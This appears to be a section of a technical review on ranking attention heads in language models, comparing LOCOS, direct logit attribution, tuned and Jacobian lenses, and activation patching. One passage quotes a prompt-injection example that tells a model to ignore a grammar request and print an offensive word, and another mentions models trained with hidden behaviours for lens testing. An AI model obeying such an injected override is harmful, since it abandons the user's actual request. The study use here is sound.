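To see the effect of each choice in a ranking, researchers must vary the choices in every combination. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, did this for scores that measure attention to part of an image. They combined two kinds of question, three sets of token positions from which to read the attention, and two collections of images to produce 12 rankings of the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. They then selected the top 100 heads from each ranking.

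The selections from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their 100 heads. Changing the images left a median of 84 heads in common, changing the kind of question left 55, and changing the token positions left 49.

Kadir and Sonntag then compared each group with random heads from the same layers in two tests. In the first, they stopped the heads from attending to the image while the model named an object in it. Blocking either of two groups, out of the 12, did far more damage than blocking any of 250 random groups. It lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 more when the object was in the image than when it was not, while blocking the random groups had almost no effect. Both groups came from rankings made by asking the model to find a named object and measuring the attention from the words of that question.

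In the second test, they forced the heads to attend to a chosen part of the image and measured how much the answer shifted to match it. None of the 12 groups did reliably better than its random controls. Individual random groups scored from −0.34 to 0.84, where zero means no effect, so the result of a comparison with just one would have depended heavily on which one was used.

This study did not test SOMP or the logit lens, so it does not show whether SOMP is better. It does suggest a way to find out. One could rank the heads of several models with signed and unsigned versions of all four scores from the earlier table, then compare every group with its own layer-matched random heads. The contrast between the two tests also suggests removing the heads' outputs as well as inverting them, because a group that redirects the model's output when inverted may not be necessary to the model.

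### LOCOS against attention-based scores

Gema and colleagues compared head rankings for a different task, in which the model has to find a known answer in a long text. Their method, LOCOS, scores a head by how much more it raises the answer's logit from the relevant passage than from the rest of the text. They compared it with the older token-matching score, which they calculated on two kinds of text. The model can copy the answer from the first kind, but has to interpret the passage in the second, NoLiMa.

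They also tested the attention-only version of LOCOS, which uses attention instead of projection. The table shows how closely Qwen3-8B's answers on NoLiMa matched the correct ones after ablation. Without ablation, the score was 0.401.

| How the heads were ranked | 5 heads ablated | 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Attention-only version | – | 0.148 |
| Older score, copied answers | 0.406 | 0.292 |
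| Older score, NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating five heads chosen by LOCOS lowered the score by 0.080, almost twice the largest drop from ablating any random group of up to 50 heads. Ablating five heads chosen by the older token-matching score slightly improved the answers. On this model, matching tokens was a poor way to find the heads that interpret a passage, even when the ranking used the same kind of question as the test.

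In the other five models, LOCOS also produced a steeper decline than the older scoring method or random heads. With 50 heads ablated, the score was close to zero in every model except Qwen3-32B, where it was 0.077. That model has 4,096 heads, so 50 are 1.2% of the total, compared with 4.3% in Qwen3-8B.

The LOCOS heads are mostly in late layers, which could explain part of their advantage over random heads drawn from the whole model. Depth is less likely to explain their advantage over the heads chosen by the older score. That score also favoured late layers in the two models for which Gema and colleagues mapped both rankings, although it picked some earlier heads too.

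### When attention alone does better

The attention-only version is the most informative comparison because it changes only one part of the method. Projection helped or made little difference in five of the six models. In Qwen3-32B, ablating 50 heads left a score of 0.346 with the attention-only version, compared with 0.077 with LOCOS.

In Gemma-3-27B, the result reversed for larger groups of heads. Ablating the 20 heads ranked highest by the attention-only version lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Projection therefore doesn't always give the better ranking, even when the correct answer is known and the rest of the method is identical. Gema and colleagues argue that the benefit of projection is reliability, since only LOCOS caused a severe loss in all six models once enough heads were ablated.

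One possible cause of the reversal is that the final matrix was applied directly to each head's output, which ignores what later layers do to it. A learned correction for the typical effect of those layers closed much of the gap for larger groups of heads. For the smallest groups, however, the uncorrected projection chose heads whose ablation did more damage than those chosen by the corrected version or by attention alone. Ignoring later layers therefore explains only part of the reversal.

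Gema and colleagues did not test the ordinary direct score, which projects the head's whole output without separating the passage from the rest of the text. Their results show the value of adding projection to the contrast, but a researcher who already has direct scores cannot tell from this study how much LOCOS would improve on them.

### Transfer to other long texts

The heads that LOCOS selects on NoLiMa also matter for other tasks, though not equally in all models. Gema and colleagues ablated the same 50 heads on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and BABILong, which asks where an object is after people have moved it around. Qwen3-8B lost most of its accuracy on both.

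Across the six models and two benchmarks, ablating the heads LOCOS selected lowered accuracy by at least 0.10 in 8 of 12 cases. Ablating random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 in 11 cases. The transfer therefore holds in most cases, but LOCOS produced the largest drop of the three selections in only six.

Ablating heads chosen by the older score did more damage on MuSiQue in three models. Gema and colleagues suggest that these questions require both copying and interpretation, so heads that copy words are important too. In BABILong, the text mentions each possible location many times, so finding a matching word is not enough. Ablating heads chosen by the older score slightly raised accuracy on BABILong in three models, while ablating those chosen by LOCOS lowered it in all six. The best ranking for a new task may therefore depend on how far the model can answer by copying.

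### Which score to use

A score based on the correct token is the natural choice when each prompt has a known answer. The explained share cannot replace it, because SOMP fits the coefficients freely for each prompt. A head that writes "France" when the answer is "Spain", and "Spain" when the answer is "France", would have an explained share of 100% for countries. Its direct score for the right country minus its score for the wrong one would be negative on every prompt, because the head pushes towards the wrong answer.

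For short prompts, the difference between the right and wrong answers' logits is usually enough to rank heads. If the answer depends on one passage in a long text, LOCOS is better supported by evidence than the older attention-based score. The attention-only version is also worth running because it needs little extra work and found more damaging groups of heads in one of the six models.

A broad concept such as colour or sentiment often has no single correct token, and the aim is usually to find heads that deal with the concept and little else. The explained share suits this aim better than a mean logit, and the caption results strongly favour it, although they come from one model. Subtracting the average logit over unrelated words from the mean logit might remove much of the logit lens's disadvantage. Basile and colleagues did not report testing this version, but it takes little enough computation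 to include in any new comparison.

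## What the projection cannot see

Every projection score described so far treats a head's output as if it went straight to the unembedding matrix. This is nearly true in the last layer. In earlier layers, many other heads and feed-forward layers process the output first, and what they compute from it may affect the answer more than its dot product with a token's direction does.

### The direct path and its three errors

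Suppose a head adds a vector $h$ to the residual stream at the position where the model predicts its answer. The final state is

$$x_{\text{final}} = b + h + R(h)$$

Here $b$ is everything the head cannot influence, and $R(h)$ is the sum of what all later parts of the model add. It depends on $h$ because those parts read a stream that contains $h$. Removing the head therefore changes the final state by more than $h$:

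$$\Delta x = h + \sum_{\text{later heads}} \Delta a + \sum_{\text{later feed-forward}} \Delta m$$

Each $\Delta a$ or $\Delta m$ is the difference between a later part's output with the head active and its output without the head. Direct logit attribution drops both sums and holds the divisor of the final normalisation fixed. Gema and colleagues call this the direct-path approximation. They list three sources of error, starting with the mildest for heads in early layers: the final normalisation, later attention heads and feed-forward layers.

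For a small output and a normalisation that divides by the root mean square, the first error has a simple form:

$$\text{effect} \approx s_h - \ell_w \, \frac{x_{\text{final}} \cdot h}{\lVert x_{\text{final}} \rVert^2}$$

Here $s_h$ is the direct score, $\ell_w$ is the token's logit, and the fraction is the share of the final state that the head supplies along that state's own direction. The head in the earlier example supplied 0.6 of a logit of 3.0, so a fraction of 0.1 gives an effect of 0.3, close to the exact drop of 0.33. The fraction differs between heads, so the error in the direct score can change their order. This error is small when the target is the difference between two close logits, because that difference replaces $\ell_w$.

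The other two errors can be much larger. A later head can amplify or cancel the output. A feed-forward layer can transform it, so that a vector unrelated to "Paris" becomes a push towards "Paris" a few layers later. In the invented cases below, the third column shows the part of the later layers' push that would disappear without the head.

| What later layers do with the output | Direct score | Later response | Logit change when the head is removed |
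|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Cancel it | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Amplify it | +2 | +1 | −3 |
| Overcorrect | +2 | −3 | +1 |
| Turn it into a push for the answer | 0 | +2 | −2 |

Suppose the rest of the model gives the answer a logit of 1. A head adds 2, and a later layer cancels this by adding −2, so the logit stays at 1. Without the head, the later layer has nothing to cancel and adds nothing, so the logit is still 1. The projection ranks the head near the top, even though ablating it doesn't change the logit.

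Self-repair produces the same numbers, so the lack of an ablation effect does not show whether the head's direct contribution to the logit was useful in the intact model. Holding the later layer at its original output does not show this either, because the resulting drop of 2 in the logit, from 1 to −1, only measures the direct score again.

### A head whose output later heads erase

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some parts of a model might clear old information from the residual stream to make room for new information. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers. They tracked the output $h$ of one first-layer head through the stream $x$ with the ratio

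$$\frac{x \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

The ratio is 1 when the stream still contains the head's whole output along that direction and 0 when it contains none. Across 300 text samples, the ratio was about 1 after the head wrote and stayed there through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 91% of the output. Subtracting the first head's output from the input to these six heads' value matrices kept the ratio at 0.91, so the six heads were responding to that output.

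The direct logit attribution scores of the first head and its erasers had opposite signs, with a correlation of −0.70. To test whether the first head's scores meant anything, Janiak and colleagues chose four tokens whose unembedding directions aligned with its output and wrote a prompt for each. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model preferred "bottom" to "top", and the head appeared to contribute to that preference. The researchers then replaced the head's input with input from unrelated texts, and its score hardly changed. The scores of four other high-scoring heads changed sharply in the same test.

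The head was pushing "bottom" above "top" whatever the text was about, and later heads were removing much of that push. This shows that direct attribution can fail badly. It doesn't show how often, because Janiak and colleagues picked the tokens to expose the failure and studied one head in one small model. They recommend using prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push cancels out. If "bottom" were correct on half the prompts and "top" on the other half, this head's mean score for the correct word minus the wrong one would be close to zero.

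### Why high scores cluster in late layers

A head in a model's last layer usually has only one feed-forward part after it. A head ten layers earlier has 21 later parts, and its signal can pass through or around each of them. The signal therefore has $2^{21}$, or about two million, possible routes to the final state at the same position, and the direct score measures only one. Most of these routes probably carry very little, but the more routes there are, the more the direct score can differ from the total effect.

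A head's output at an earlier position can affect the prediction only if a head in a later layer attends to that position, so a score computed at the last position leaves that output out.

The high-scoring heads in late layers could therefore reflect the method as much as the model. Gema and colleagues checked this in Gemma-3-27B with a tuned lens, a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each layer $l$, it learns a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector that turn the residual stream into a state from which the unembedding matrix can approximate the model's final prediction. A head's corrected score for a token $w$ is then

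$$u_w \cdot A_l h$$

Most high scores stayed in layers 35 to 60, but the correction raised two heads in layer 11 that the direct score had ranked too low to select.

This is some evidence that the late cluster is real, but the tuned lens may have a similar bias. If the state at layer 11 predicts the final answer poorly, training pushes that layer's matrix towards predictions close to the average, and such a matrix will tend to give every head in the layer a small score. The late cluster could therefore still appear after the correction even if some early heads were important.

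The same correction only partly explained why attention-only scoring found more damaging groups of heads in Gemma-3-27B. Feed-forward layers, the third source of error, could account for some of the remaining difference. A score based on attention does not depend on what a head writes, so it does not penalise a head whose output becomes useful only after a feed-forward layer has transformed it.

### Activation patching selects different heads

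Gema and colleagues' activation-patching ranking includes the effects of later layers, which the direct score leaves out. They ran the model once with the relevant passage and once with it removed or scrambled. They then copied one head's activation from the first run into the second and measured how far the correct answer's logit recovered relative to its strongest competitor.

| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
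|---|---|---|
| Layers of the top ten heads, LOCOS | 29 to 34 | 0, 35, 41 and 47 |
| Layers of the top ten heads, patching | 22 to 35 | 35 to 45 |
| Heads in both top tens | 2 | 3 |

Both methods favour late layers, which Gema and colleagues take as further evidence that the cluster is real. But this form of patching may also underrate early heads, because an early head that directs later heads to the passage cannot restore the answer in a run where the passage is missing.

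In Qwen3-8B, two of the ten heads with the highest direct scores were also among the ten that mattered most when patched individually. Two random sets of ten from the model's 1,152 heads would share fewer than 0.1 heads on average, so the two rankings are related. But a high direct score is still weak evidence that any particular head is important by itself.

Ablating the whole group does not show which of its heads matter. If only 20 heads in a group of 50 contribute, ablating the group can cause the same collapse as it would if all 50 did. For example, LOCOS ranks several layer-0 heads in Gemma-3-12B highly, but patching does not. Gema and colleagues suggest that later layers may cancel or transform what these heads write, or that other heads may do the same job, in which case patching one head at a time understates their importance.

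One could test this by ablating the selected group while leaving its layer-0 heads active. If those heads share a function with others in the group, the model should keep some of its performance. If performance collapses as completely as it does with the whole group ablated, the layer-0 heads probably added little.

Patching every head took Gema and colleagues roughly a hundred times as much computation as LOCOS, and they did it for only two models. Patching just the 50 highest-scoring heads would take less computation and would show which of them matter individually, but it would still miss important heads with low direct scores.

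### Trained lenses for layers and heads

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) summarises the case for the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens was biased towards certain tokens, unreliable in early layers and unusable on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The tuned lens's learned matrix can correct for differences in how each layer stores information.

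Gema and colleagues argue that a linear lens can correct the errors from the final normalisation and from later heads, but not those from feed-forward layers. For later heads, this holds only while their attention weights stay fixed, because no fixed matrix can reproduce the effect of a head that changes where later heads attend. A matrix applied to one position also cannot capture information that a later head moves to another position.

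Training the matrix to predict the output can also give a high score to a head that has no effect on the answer. Suppose two directions in the residual stream are always active together in the training texts, but only the first affects the answer. A lens that reads the second direction predicts the answer just as well as one that reads the first, so a head that writes only in the second could get a high score.

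In some studies, the choice of lens makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines whether explanations from one language model carry over to another, repeated an analysis with tuned lenses instead of the logit lens and found nearly the same results. This was an exploratory check with a single training run per lens.

In *Attention Lens*, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) trained a separate matrix for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Each matrix turns its head's output directly into scores for the whole vocabulary, and was trained to make those scores match the model's final predictions. Together the matrices have about 5.5 billion parameters, more than 30 times as many as the model. Training them took about 1,200 GPU-hours per layer, or 14,400 in total.

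In one example, Sakarvadia and colleagues asked the model to correct the grammar of a short sentence. Their lens for head 9.8 gave mostly punctuation and common words. When they added an instruction to ignore that request and print "Nazi", the lens's top tokens included "German", "Holocaust" and "Reich". The head's output clearly changed with the prompt, but a head that only carried the topic could produce the same list, because the lens is trained to predict the model's output from whatever information is available. They left tests of causal fidelity to future work.

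An Attention Lens is also poorly suited to ranking. Each matrix is trained to predict the entire output from one head, so the scores of different heads do not add up to a logit and may not be on the same scale. It is better used to suggest labels for heads that ablation has already shown to matter.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid training a predictor. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer $l$ and position $t$ alters the final state at the same or a later position $t'$:

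$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial x_{l,t}}\right]$$

Averaging over many positions in 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer. The logit lens is the special case in which this matrix is the identity.

Gurnee and colleagues mainly apply the lens to whole states, but the same matrix gives a corrected score for a head, $u_w \cdot J_l h$, which includes the average response of later heads and feed-forward layers. If a later layer reliably cancels a head's contribution of +2, the corrected score is close to zero.

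With this correction, however, the scores no longer add up to the logit. In the worked example, the rest of the model contributes 1, the head's corrected score is 0 and the later layer's score is −2. These add up to −1, but the actual logit is 1, because the head's score and the later layer's score both include the cancellation.

The J-lens also estimates the effect of a small change, averaged over many prompts, whereas ablation makes a large change in a particular prompt. Suppose a head supplies a signal of 2, and a later neuron adds to the answer's logit twice the amount by which the signal exceeds 1. The neuron adds 2, and removing the head lowers the logit by that 2. The slope at this point is also 2, and multiplying it by the signal gives a predicted loss of 4. If the neuron is active in only 10% of the prompts behind the average, the average slope is 0.2 and the predicted loss is 0.4.

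The J-lens averages over later positions as well as the current one, so it measures a general tendency to produce a word now or soon. That suits a search for concepts, but an average restricted to the same position would be better for ranking heads on their support for the next token. Gurnee and colleagues also tried this variant, and their main results were similar.

They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens and the logit lens agreed closely in the last several layers, and the J-lens gave readable results at some depths where the logit lens did not. In roughly the first third of the model, the J-lens results were also mostly unreadable, and the researchers do not know whether the cause is the model or the lens. The J-lens correction is therefore likely to change little for the late heads that dominate projection rankings. Early heads have the greatest need for the correction,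 but it is also least reliable for them.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens on Qwen3.5-4B. They trained hidden behaviours into the model, extracted the main directions in which its weights had changed, and checked how highly each lens ranked words for the hidden behaviour. The J-lens gave a better median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the ranking combined across all layers, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

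A revised version, the J++-lens, improved the combined ranking in all 12 settings. It averages separately over eight groups of similar states and weights the groups by how well they reveal intermediate steps in a set of puzzles with known answers. The improvement suggests that averaging over very different contexts causes part of the J-lens's error. When Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the two models' activations instead of their weights, both lenses gave mixed results.

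In an informal replication on GPT-2, the J-lens recovered the model's own next token less well than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It was also worse at predicting the next few tokens, a test that should have favoured it. The replication averaged over at most 150 text sequences instead of 1,000, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The largest model tested had only 355 million parameters, and Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know how their findings depend on model size. The replication is a reason to test the J-lens on each new model before relying on it.

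The lens can also need changes for a different architecture. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that pass a text through the same layers repeatedly. The lens gave poor readings when it measured effects on the final state, but it worked when it measured effects on other targets within the computation. Interventions along the resulting directions changed the models' answers as predicted.

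None of these studies used the J-lens to rank heads for an answer and compared the ablation results with those of a direct score. That comparison would show whether the correction helps enough to justify the computation. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 prompts, computing the matrices takes about four million backward passes, though researchers can run them in batches and need to do so only once per model.

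### Heads that affect where later heads attend

Even a perfect map from each layer to the vocabulary would miss some of what heads do. Before normalisation, a later head with query $q$ and key matrix $W_K$ gives position $j$ an attention score of $q \cdot W_K x_j$. If an earlier head adds $h$ at that position, the score changes by

$$q \cdot W_K h = (W_K^\top q) \cdot h$$

A head can change a later head's attention scores by writing along $W_K^\top q$, where $W_K$ is the later head's key matrix and $q$ is its query. This direction depends on the later head and the prompt, and it can be at right angles to the unembedding direction of the answer.

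Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found an example in Claude Haiku 3.5, a head that often attends between a place and something that does not belong with it. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others.

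In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a phrase about having a laugh. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at the position of that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Projecting the earlier head's output might reveal words related to Zambia, but scoring it against the word that follows "a" would not reveal that the output helps determine where a later head attends.

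Gurnee and colleagues found a group of heads with a similarly indirect role. They looked for heads whose OV circuits copy J-lens directions from one position to another and ablated the top 1% of those in the middle layers. This changed the model's most likely next token at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for layer-matched random heads. The researchers also planted concepts in the model's activations and asked what it detected. Ablating the selected heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while ablating the random heads did not reduce it. A direct score on ordinary text could easily rank the selected heads low, even though the model relies on them to report planted concepts.

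A projection also doesn't show why a head attended where it did. Another head in Haiku 3.5 attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after the rhyming word "dream", then raises the score for a line break. The projection shows only the line break. Luger and colleagues found the rhyme in the query-key circuit.

### Features without a token

A vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so some tokens will score highly for almost any vector. A list of top tokens is therefore no evidence that the vector represents a concept with a name.

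Some concepts take several tokens to express. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens shows "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", so a person reading the list must notice that they belong together. Similarly, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them.

The model can also use information without storing it in a form that resembles a word. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with an adjective, but no token for "adjective" appeared near the top of the J-lens readings. When the model was asked what part of speech would come next, such tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage. Similarly, the model could use the number of characters in a line to place a line break without any number appearing in the readings, but numbers near the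 correct count appeared when it was asked to count.

Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of a state resembles words by approximating it as a weighted sum of a few J-lens directions with positive coefficients, much as SOMP does with unembedding directions. The approximation never accounted for more than about 10% of the variance. The median was 6% to 7% for vectors that represented named concepts.

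The small, word-like part of the representation had most of the influence over what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, then replaced that item's representation with another item's. Replacing only the word-like part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced only the rest.

These results support using vocabulary directions to study what a model is about to answer. They also make a low explained share hard to interpret, because the vocabulary directions may capture a small but decisive part of a head's output, or they may have little to do with what the head does.

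### Heads with several jobs

Earlier work had found that an early-layer head in Haiku 3.5 helps measure the width of a line. Luger and colleagues examined the head on a broad range of text and found three behaviours. It attends from one line break to the previous one, which is the known role. It also connects the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

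The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to check whether these three behaviours were distinct. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed a separate cluster for each behaviour. This does not prove that the behaviours are independent, and the researchers use the method mainly to suggest hypotheses. The first analysis missed a limit even in the year behaviour, where the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

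A single score does not show that the head has several unrelated functions. If the discovery set contains only prompts about line breaks, the head appears to have one function, and held-out prompts of the same kind will support that conclusion. Ablating the head would also disrupt its work on years and long words, but a specificity test would detect this only if it included prompts with years or long words. If the discovery set is mixed, the mean score combines three unrelated kinds of output. Clustering the outputs and scoring each cluster separately would be more informative.

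A head can keep such jobs separate because it can write in many directions. A single feed-forward neuron writes along only one, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its uses. Ablating a whole head may therefore remove more than necessary. If the jobs use different directions, one could remove only the directions associated with one job. Luger and colleagues propose a stricter test, which they have not carried out, that would split the head into three parts and check that the parts together reproduce the original output.

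The opposite mistake is to describe a head's job too narrowly. Earlier work also described a head in the same model as selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but the texts on which it was most active contained no such questions. Luger and colleagues found that it copies information from tokens that the model has marked as relevant, including in dialogue and sentiment classification. Their best guess is that this is one general job, though they are not fully convinced. A researcher who found this head by scoring answer letters would probably describe it too narrowly, and testing it on more multiple-choice questions would not correct the description.
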